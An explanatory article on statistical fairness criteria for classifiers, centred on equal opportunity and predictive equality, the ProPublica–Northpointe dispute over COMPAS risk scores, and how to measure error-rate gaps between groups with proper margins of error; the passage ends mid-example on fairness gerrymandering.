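# Equal opportunity and predictive equality: equal error rates as a test of fair classification, and Chouldechova's proof of its limits

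## Risk scores, error rates and the dispute over COMPAS

Equal opportunity and predictive equality are two criteria for judging whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes using data about them. A bank may use one to pick out applicants likely to repay a loan, and a court may use one to pick out defendants likely to reoffend. Any such rule wrongly flags some people and wrongly passes over others. Each criterion requires one of these two kinds of mistake to be equally common in every group. Most of the difficulty is in defining "equally common", because the same number of mistakes can be measured as a share of several different sets of people.

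Public argument over such comparisons grew quickly in 2016 with a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

### From a score to four cells

Most classifiers of this kind work in two steps. A model uses recorded information, such as age and previous arrests, to compute a score for each person, with higher scores for people who look more likely to have the predicted outcome. Someone then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everyone whose score is above it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses S for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the person goes on to reoffend and Y = 0 if not. The score only ranks people. The threshold sets the point in the ranking where consequences begin, and the data don't determine where that point should be.

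Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the classifier flagged them and whether they had the predicted event. In an invented group A of 2,000 people, 1,000 have the event. The classifier flags 900 of the 2,000, 700 rightly and 200 wrongly.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (Y = 1) | 700 true positives (TP) | 300 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
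| Event does not happen (Y = 0) | 200 false positives (FP) | 800 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the classifier flagged the person, whether the result is good for them (a loan) or bad (a night in jail). Each basic rate is a fraction computed from the counts in these cells.

| Rate | A share of which people? | Formula | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
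| Base rate, or prevalence | Everyone in the group | (TP + FN) / everyone | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | People for whom the event does not happen | FP / (FP + TN) | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | People for whom the event happens | FN / (FN + TP) | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | People for whom the event happens | TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
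| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged people | TP / (TP + FP) | 700 / 900 = 78% |

The second column deserves more attention than the formulas, because the same 200 false positives are 20% of the people who never had the event, 22% of the people the classifier flagged, and 10% of the whole group. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could call any of them "the share wrongly flagged". The FPR is the share of people without the event who were flagged, while the PPV is the share of flagged people who had the event. Only the base rate does not depend on the classifier. The other four measures change with the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer flags, so the FPR cannot rise and the FNR cannot fall.

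Predictive equality holds when the FPR is the same in every group. Equal opportunity holds when the TPR is the same in every group. Since the FNR is one minus the TPR, this is equivalent to equal false negative rates. Equal opportunity is usually applied where the positive outcome is desirable, as when Y = 1 means repaying a loan and a flag means receiving the loan. A classifier that equalises both the FPR and the FNR satisfies equalized odds, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance. Predictive parity is a separate criterion that holds when the PPV is the same in every group.

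A second group, B, also has 2,000 people, but only 600 of them have the event, so its base rate is 30%. To match group A's error rates, the classifier would have to flag 420 of those 600 people (70%) and wrongly flag 280 of the other 1,400 (20%). Even with equal error rates, group B would have 80 more false positives than group A.

### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. The questionnaire has 137 items, which do not include race. Defendants answer some of them, and others come from criminal records. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The company keeps the exact formula secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8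 to 10 "high".

In 2008 the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had crowded jails. Instead of building another, it chose to use COMPAS to help identify defendants who could go home before trial. On 23 May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article that called the software "biased against blacks". The article opened with pairs of defendants whose scores had turned out wrong, but it based its claim on aggregate counts.

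ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters calculated its error rates. Through a public records request, they obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the error rates, they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. They treated both "medium" and "high" scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, both interest supervision agencies more than low scores do. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein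 describes a fault he found in how ProPublica had processed these data, but the two sides argued over the original counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not flagged, arrested again (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, not arrested again (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
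| FPR | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| FNR | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. Both disparities disadvantaged Black defendants, who were more often detained in error, or at least at greater risk of it, and less often released in error.

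These error rates describe the COMPAS score, not the decisions of the judges who saw it. John Hurley, the judge who ran most of Broward County's release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Defendants with higher scores did stay slightly longer in jail before trial, but ProPublica pointed out that they may also be poorer and less able to post bond.

ProPublica's counts hold up better than its wording. The table in *Machine Bias* gives 44.9% and 23.5% beside the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", and a reader could easily take these as shares of all defendants, or of the defendants with the label. They are shares of the people who did not reoffend. In a reply to its critics that July, ProPublica made the mistake itself, writing that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white ones. The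 true figures for flagged defendants are 805 out of 2,174, or 37%, for Black defendants and 349 out of 854, or 41%, for white defendants. With that denominator the disparity changes sign. (As shares of all defendants in each group the figures would be 22% and 14%.)

### The replies

In a July 2016 report, Northpointe argued that ProPublica had looked at the wrong errors. In its view, courts need to know how often flagged defendants go on to reoffend, and this rate was about the same for Black and white defendants. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article on risk assessment and race, gives Northpointe's figures as roughly 60% for any new arrest and 20% for a violent one. Equality in this rate is called predictive parity, and ProPublica's own table approximately shows it, with 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffending and 59% of flagged white defendants. The small difference is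 in the direction of greater leniency towards Black defendants.

The company also said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. This is a fair objection to using the FPR to interpret one defendant's score. The FPR is calculated only among people who do not reoffend, and a judge at a bail hearing cannot yet know whether the defendant is one of them. The PPV is calculated among people scored as high risk, whom the judge can identify. But the objection does not show that the FPR is a poor way to audit the tool once the outcomes are known.

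ProPublica responded from the defendant's perspective. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in how likely the tool is to flag him anyway, and that chance was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and yet, "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased."

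ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a weaker argument, based on likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. Its own PPVs contradict this. A flag raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds started lower and were still slightly lower after the flag.

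A further reply came in September 2016 from three criminal justice researchers with no stake in the product. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, held that the accepted test of bias, taken from educational and psychological testing, is whether a given score means the same thing for everyone. This property is calibration. It differs from predictive parity in that it concerns each score separately, where predictive parity lumps together everyone above the threshold. Reanalysing 5,278 of ProPublica's cases, they found these rates of new arrest:

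| COMPAS category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The match is close at high scores but looser at low ones. When they put the 10-point score and race into one regression, race added no statistically significant information about who would be arrested again. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) got a similar result from about 5,000 of the cases in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

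Flores and colleagues also criticized how ProPublica had set up its error rates. They argued that COMPAS sorts people into three categories and makes no yes-or-no prediction, so ProPublica had imposed a two-way split on it. If two classes are needed, the recommended practice is to try both possible cutoffs. They did so, but the results support their case less than they suggest.

| Who counts as flagged | FPR, white | FPR, Black | FNR, white | FNR, Black | PPV, white | PPV, Black |
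|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 22% | 42% | 50% | 28% | 59% | 65% |
| High only | 5% | 14% | 80% | 62% | 73% | 75% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate in both groups and narrows the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 9. But the rate for Black defendants goes from about twice the rate for white defendants to about three times. ProPublica had reported the same pattern in its larger sample, where the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The choice of threshold did not create the disparity. Chouldechova plotted the error rates and found them unbalanced across the whole range of thresholds, while the PPVs were roughly equal at every threshold from 4 upwards.

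Their objection to the sample is stronger, though perhaps as a criticism of Broward County rather than of ProPublica. Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial. But the county was using the scores on people awaiting trial, so it seems fair to test them on that group. If the scales do not suit that group, the county's use of them was a problem whatever the error rates.

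By the autumn hardly anyone disputed the main figures. Mayson concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right but emphasised different measures of equality. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of researchers, working separately, had concluded that the two findings were bound to occur together in groups with such different rates of arrest. Broward County told the reporters that it had not changed how it used the scores. The two sides disagreed about whether a fair score has to equalise the chance that a flag is right or the chance that a person who will not reoffend gets one, so a better data set or a more careful regression would not have ended the argument.

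## Choosing which error rate should be equal

ProPublica compared error rates without proposing a definition of fairness. Within fifteen months of its article, three groups of researchers had published definitions based on such rates. The definitions overlap considerably and some have misleading names, so it helps to state each one before asking when to use it.

### The definitions

Every definition uses three facts about a person: the group G, the true outcome Y (1 if the event happens), and the classifier's decision Ŷ (1 for a flag). Group a's true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a), the probability of a flag among people in the group who have the event.

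Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group. With two outcomes and two groups, this gives two equations:

- For people with the event: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)
- For people without it: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

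Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for people with the event, Y = 1, which Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome. If that outcome is repaying a loan, the criterion does not limit how the bank treats people who would default. Because equal opportunity is the weaker requirement, it usually costs the bank less than equalized odds.

Predictive equality keeps only the equation for people without the event. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the name in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a paper about detention before trial. In their coding, Y = 1 means the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and Ŷ = 1 means detention. Predictive equality holds when defendants who would not commit such a crime face the same detention rate in every racial group. The name is unfortunately easy to confuse with predictive parity, the criterion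 Northpointe relied on.

Equal opportunity ignores how a classifier treats people with the negative outcome, and predictive equality ignores how it treats people with the positive outcome. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, give an extreme example from hiring. An employer hires one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so the true positive rate is 50% for both sexes and equal opportunity holds. But the employer also rejects the only unqualified woman and hires 94 of the 95 unqualified men. Similarly, if Broward County had required only predictive equality from COMPAS, it would have had no reason to object that the score missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones.

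Equalized odds closes both gaps, but the groups can still receive offers at different rates. In another example from Makhlouf and colleagues, 16 of 20 male applicants and 2 of 20 female applicants are qualified. An employer who makes offers to half of the qualified applicants in each group, and to nobody else, chooses eight men and one woman. The authors worry that such decisions preserve the gap in qualifications over time, though they say it is controversial whether this is a fault of the criterion.

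All three criteria can be checked from the outcomes, groups and decisions alone. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious". An auditor can apply them to a secret formula like the one behind COMPAS, but they don't explain why the rates differ.

### What happens when the labels are swapped

Equal opportunity and predictive equality both depend on which outcome someone chooses to label Y = 1. Suppose group B from the invented example consists of loan applicants. Of its 2,000 members, 600 would repay and 1,400 would default. The bank lends to 420 of the repayers and 280 of the defaulters.

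| Group B | Y = 1 is repaying, a flag is a loan | Y = 1 is defaulting, a flag is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 repayers get no loan | False negatives, FNR = 30% | False positives, FPR = 30% |
| 280 of 1,400 defaulters get a loan | False positives, FPR = 20% | False negatives, FNR = 20% |

The bank has treated everyone in the same way in both columns. To see why the rates trade places, write Y′ = 1 − Y and Ŷ′ = 1 − Ŷ for the swapped labels. Then

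P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = P(Ŷ′ = 0 | Y′ = 0) = 1 − P(Ŷ′ = 1 | Y′ = 0).

The true positive rate under one coding of Y is one minus the false positive rate under the opposite coding. Requiring that repayers get loans equally often in every group is therefore equal opportunity if Y = 1 means repaying, and predictive equality if Y = 1 means defaulting. Hardt and colleagues are not quite consistent about the coding. They give "default on loan" as an example of Y and, a page later, "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of Y = 1.

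Equalized odds does not change when the coding is swapped, because it covers both error rates, but predictive parity does. In the first coding, the PPV is the share of loans that are repaid, 420 of 700 or 60%. In the second, it is the share of refusals that were correct, 1,120 of 1,300 or 86%.

This is why the criminal justice literature sometimes uses "equality of opportunity", confusingly, to mean equal *false* positive rates. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, uses the phrase for equal false positive rates among people who do not reoffend. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) likewise applies it to accuracy among people who did not reoffend. Both uses are correct because, with Y = 1 for reoffending, the advantaged outcome is Y = 0, and the people with a claim to better treatment are those who do not reoffend.

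Confusing the error rates can do real damage when the flag is meant to help. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Their model predicts who will complete a programme, so that advisers can contact the students who may not. When the paper describes errors, "positive" means predicted to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. Equal true positive rates would then mean that advisers correctly leave successful students alone equally often in every group. To treat the students who need help equally, the false positive rate has to be equal instead. (For one measure of accuracy, the paper reverses the scores and makes at-risk students the positive class.) It is safer to state the criterion in words first,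 naming the people and the treatment, and then look up the corresponding rate.

### Disparate mistreatment covers both sides

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed the broader idea of disparate mistreatment, which a classifier causes when its misclassification rate differs between groups. There are five ways to measure that rate. The table gives all five for groups A and B, with group B classified at group A's error rates.

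| Rate | A share of which people? | Group A | Group B | Name of the criterion when equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Everyone | 500 / 2,000 = 25% | 460 / 2,000 = 23% | Equal accuracy |
| False positive rate | People without the event | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 280 / 1,400 = 20% | Predictive equality |
| False negative rate | People with the event | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | 180 / 600 = 30% | Equal opportunity |
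| False discovery rate | Flagged people | 200 / 900 = 22% | 280 / 700 = 40% | Predictive parity |
| False omission rate | People not flagged | 300 / 1,100 = 27% | 180 / 1,300 = 14% | Equal negative predictive value |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the complements used in the last column. The false discovery rate is one minus the PPV, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too. The false omission rate is likewise one minus the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people for whom the event does not happen.

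Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on error rates from this family. In Zafar's terms, ProPublica found disparate mistreatment in the false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe replied that there was hardly any in the false discovery rate. Calling a classifier "free of disparate mistreatment" therefore means very little without specifying the rate. Some later writers, including Makhlouf and colleagues, use the term only for equalized odds, which obscures the need to specify one. Chouldechova proved that, except in special cases, a classifier cannot equalize all three rates across groups with different base rates.

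Two groups with the same FNR and FPR can still have different overall error rates, because the base rate determines how much each kind of mistake counts toward the total. Overall error equals the base rate times the FNR, plus the remaining share of the group times the FPR. For group A that is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 20% = 25%, and for group B it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 23%. These groups are a counterexample to Makhlouf and colleagues' proposition that equalized odds always brings equal overall accuracy, which generally fails when base rates differ.

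### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

The title of Zafar's paper names two older ideas from discrimination law. In the paper's formal version, disparate treatment occurs when people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, such as gender, get different decisions. Disparate impact occurs when the classifier flags a larger share of one group than of another. Zafar and colleagues distinguish these from disparate mistreatment with an invented example in which police must decide which pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The police know whether each person has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene.

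| Person | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Man 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Stop | – |
| Man 3 | No | Yes | No | Stop | – | Stop |
| Woman 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | – | Stop |
| Woman 2 | Yes | No | No | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 3 | No | No | Yes | – | Stop | – |

Man 1 and Woman 1 look the same to the police, and so do Man 2 and Woman 2. These two pairs are the test for disparate treatment.

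C1 passes that test because it stops all four. But it stops all three men and only two of the three women, which is disparate impact. It also stops both armed men but misses one of the two armed women, so its false negative rate is 0% for men and 50% for women, which is disparate mistreatment.

C2 stops two people of each sex, so it has no disparate impact. It stops Man 1 and lets Woman 1 go, which is disparate treatment. It makes no mistakes about the men, but it misses one of the two armed women and stops the only unarmed one.

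C3 also stops two of each sex. It treats Man 2 and Woman 2 differently, which is disparate treatment. But there is no disparate mistreatment, because its error rates are the same for men and women. In each group, it misses half of the armed people and stops the one unarmed person.

C3 is also the worst of the three at finding weapons. It is wrong about four of the six people, compared with three for C1 and two for C2. Error rates can be equal but high, and the criterion does not detect this. One rule can satisfy all three ideas in this example. A rule that stops only people who have a bulge and are near a crime scene would stop Man 1 and Woman 1, pass all three tests, and make two mistakes, as few as C2. This is possible partly because the base rates are equal, with two of three people armed in each group.

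### Who is harmed, and as a share of whom

The papers mostly agree that the choice should start with who is harmed by a mistake. If a flag leads to a penalty, those people are the false positives, and if it leads to help, they are the false negatives. Zafar and colleagues recommend equal false positive rates for decisions about jail before trial, citing Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For loans they recommend equal false negative rates. Makhlouf and colleagues agree and add that one employer may need both criteria, because the serious error in hiring is to reject a qualified applicant, while in firing it is to flag someone who does the job well.

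Applying a criterion from one setting to the other can hurt the group it was meant to protect. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical critique of equal false positive rates, considers a flag that gives defendants a benefit. If Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, equalising the rates means raising the threshold for them, so fewer of them get the benefit. The paper argues that false positive rates came to seem important because of particular features of the COMPAS case. This seems a sound warning against using predictive equality everywhere, but it doesn't settle whether predictive equality was the right test for COMPAS.

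Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020, *Case Study*) built a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney's office that predicts who will be booked into jail or face a new case within six months. COMPAS predicts the same sort of event, but this office uses the prediction differently. Staff prepare a social services plan for each person the model ranks near the top, and use it only if that person comes back. A false positive wastes some staff time and does the person little harm. People who return and have no plan waiting lose out, so the team looked at false negatives.

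The programme's small size then made some rates nearly useless. Staff could prepare plans for only 150 of 415,614 people, and 18,374 of the 415,614 returned. Of the 150 people ranked highest, 109 returned. The false negative rate was therefore over 99%, and would have been close to that for any group under any model. The false omission rate was 4.4%, the same as the base rate to one decimal place. The team instead compared true positive rates, which it calls recall. Groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates, but gaps in recall are easier to see. Recalls of 0.66% and 0.81% differ by almost a quarter, while the matching false negative rates, 99.34% and 99.19%, look nearly identical. The team identifies equal recall with Hardt's equal opportunity. Returning to court is hardly an "advantaged" outcome, but being flagged is an advantage here. All this assumes that the services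 help, which Rodolfa and colleagues say the city should keep testing.

Some flags are hard to classify as a penalty or a help. At the Ontario college, a student who is coping well may take an adviser's call as a sign that she does not belong. McConvey and colleagues count that stigma as a harm, along with the neglect of students the model misses. Where false positives and false negatives both do serious harm, there is a case for equalized odds, or at least for reporting both error rates.

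After identifying the harmful mistake, an analyst must still choose the denominator for its error rate. For a penalty, Rodolfa and colleagues list three candidates: false positives as a share of the whole group, of the people flagged (the false discovery rate), and of the people without the event (the false positive rate). *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares the false discovery rate to the proportion of people in jail who are innocent, and the false positive rate to the proportion of innocent people who are in jail. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) link the false discovery rate to the decision-maker's perspective and the false positive rate to the innocent defendant's, the same two perspectives as in the COMPAS dispute.

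Amsterdam chose the share of the whole group. The city had built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and a flag could lead to demands for bank statements or a visit to the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
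|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (FDR) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by every other measure. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across the groups, and it thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

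This is a reasonable aim, but the measure understates the problem for blameless non-Dutch applicants. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate times the share of the group with nothing to investigate. The table implies that this second share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones, so a 29% gap in the city's measure corresponds to a 70% gap in the false positive rate. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7% and nothing else had changed, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch one. Predictive equality would have been the better choice for anyone who thinks these chances should be equal.

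### Statistical parity, which needs no outcomes

All five of Zafar's rates require the true outcome, but statistical parity, also called demographic parity, does not. It holds when the classifier flags the same share of every group, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). Zafar and colleagues call its absence disparate impact.

Hardt and colleagues developed their criteria partly as an alternative to statistical parity, and they repeat two objections to it from earlier work. One is that statistical parity does not ensure fairness. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, and would pass as long as it lent to the same percentage of each. This can easily happen unintentionally when the bank has little data about the second group. The other objection is that statistical parity can rule out a perfect classifier, which always satisfies equalized odds. In the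 invented example, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag 1,000 people in group A and 600 in group B. To satisfy statistical parity at 800 each, it would have to miss 200 people in group A who have the event and flag 200 in group B who do not.

The size of the conflict follows from a short calculation. A group's flagged share is its base rate times the TPR, plus the rest of the group times the FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

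difference in flagged shares = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

For groups A and B, the gap in flag rates is (70% − 20%) × 20 percentage points, or 10 points, which matches the 45% of group A and 35% of group B that the classifier flags. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive from the same relation that both criteria can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, people without the event are as likely to be flagged as people with it, so the classifier is no better than random selection.

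McNamara had earlier proved the same formula and concluded, more hopefully, that equalized odds makes the gap in flagged shares smaller than the gap in base rates. This holds for any classifier that is better than chance but not perfect, because its TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1. In the example, equalized odds cuts the gap in half. The gap shrinks further only as the classifier becomes less accurate at telling positives from negatives.

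Bargh and colleagues use an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications to show the drawback of insisting on statistical parity. One third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, as would 10% of the young workers. If the bank preselects 70% of the repayers and 30% of the others in each group, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers. The bank can instead preselect 30% of each group and still include 70% of the repayers in each. But it then preselects 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young workers who would not. This satisfies equal opportunity and statistical parity but violates predictive equality.

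There are still good reasons to use statistical parity. Zafar and colleagues prefer it where the only records are of past human decisions that may have been biased, as in recruitment. Mitchell and colleagues add cases where the outcome is unobserved, or is measured less well for one group than for another. Someone may also regard an accurately measured difference between groups as unjust, and not want decisions to reflect it. Public bodies often have to use statistical parity because they have no reliable outcome data. According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent check for risk profiling, and its framework does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. Such a check can pass a classifier whose error rates are far apart, or fail one whose error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise anyone who uses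 it to first find out, or at least estimate, whether the base rates differ.

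## Measuring the error rates in each group

Once an auditor has chosen an error rate, measuring it is mostly counting. The result still depends on which cases the auditor counts and how many of them there are. A careful audit goes through these steps:

1. Fix the threshold at the setting people really use. Error rates at any other threshold belong to a classifier that nobody is running.
2. Take cases that the developers did not use to train the model. A model usually fits its own training cases too well, so error rates measured on them come out too low, and not necessarily by the same amount in each group.
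3. Split the cases by true outcome, and keep only the people who belong in the denominator of the chosen rate.
4. In each group, work out what share of these people the classifier got wrong.
5. Report the gap between the groups with its margin of error.
6. Repeat the exercise at other thresholds, in case someone later changes the setting, and within subgroups such as the women of each ethnicity.

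The third step assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is often unwise. The fourth requires knowing each person's group, but many organisations have only an estimate of it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) deals with audits that use each person's probability of belonging to a group. The measured disparity can be far from the true one if the average of those probabilities differs much from the group's real share of the population.

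### How far chance can move a gap

Suppose a new classifier wrongly flags 300 of the 1,000 people in group A who do not have the event, and 180 of the 1,400 in group B. The false positive rates are 30% and 12.9%, a gap of 17.1 percentage points. Next year's cases would give somewhat different counts even if nothing about the classifier or the groups had changed. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically move for this reason:

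SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

Here p is a group's false positive rate and n is the number of its members without the event. The formula gives √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.129 × 0.871/1,400), or 1.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of about 14 to 20 points. By the same formula, ProPublica's 21.4-point gap between Black and white defendants has a margin of 3.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

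Suppose the auditor has only 50 people without the event in group A and 70 in group B, and the classifier wrongly flags 15 and 9 of them. The rates are still 30% and 12.9%, but the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people in each group.

The n in the formula counts only the people in the denominator of the rate, not everyone in the group. If 2% of a group of 2,000 have the event, the false negative rate is calculated from only 40 people. A measured rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

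Analysts also go wrong by calculating an interval for each group and checking whether the two overlap. In the small audit, group A's interval (17% to 43%) overlaps group B's (5% to 21%), yet the interval for the gap excludes zero. A worse mistake is to conclude that the rates are equal because the interval for the gap includes zero. An audit of a very small group will nearly always produce such an interval. It is more useful to ask whether a gap as large as the far end of the interval would be acceptable.

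### The largest gap among many groups

Chance can widen or narrow the measured gap between two groups chosen in advance. But when an auditor compares forty groups and reports the difference between the highest and lowest error rates, chance tends to exaggerate that difference, because it helped push those groups to the extremes. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined the summaries of disparity used in research papers and common auditing software, such as the largest difference, the largest ratio and the average distance from the mean. In their simulations, all of these summaries overstated the true disparity.

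One of their examples has 100 groups of 50 people and a classifier that is 80% accurate in every group. The accuracy measured in a group of 50 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The highest and lowest measured accuracies will therefore typically be more than 25 points apart, even though the true accuracy is the same in every group. An auditor who compared this gap with the gap among five large groups would wrongly conclude that the classifier was less fair across the 100 groups.

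For one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

The remedy is to estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example, the measured variance averages 0.0032, all of it noise, and the subtraction brings it to about zero. (When the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.)

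Putting an interval around the corrected figure takes more care. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. But the original data already contain sampling noise, and each redraw adds another round of it. Subtracting the noise once leaves the second round in. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice as much from each redrawn figure. They tested this "double correction" on 1,000 simulated datasets in each of four situations:

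| True accuracy across groups | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Each percentage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance. When the groups were truly equal, none of the intervals from the first two methods contained it.

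The correction can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 48,842 people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 30% of them. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the group's true positive rate. The true positive rate appeared to vary substantially by race and by age, with high statistical confidence, but the intervals for this variation included zero once the correction was applied.

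This does not show that the model served all the groups equally well, because 15 people are too few to show that. Some analysts avoid the problem by dropping the smallest groups, but Lum and colleagues dislike this because it can leave out people who are already marginalised. A variance also does not identify which group is worst off. It seems best suited to choosing between many candidate models, when reported alongside each group's error rate and margin of error.

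### Balance that hides imbalance

The case for looking at small groups anyway comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that flags Black men and white women and nobody else. If the event is equally common in all four combinations, the false positive rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
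|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

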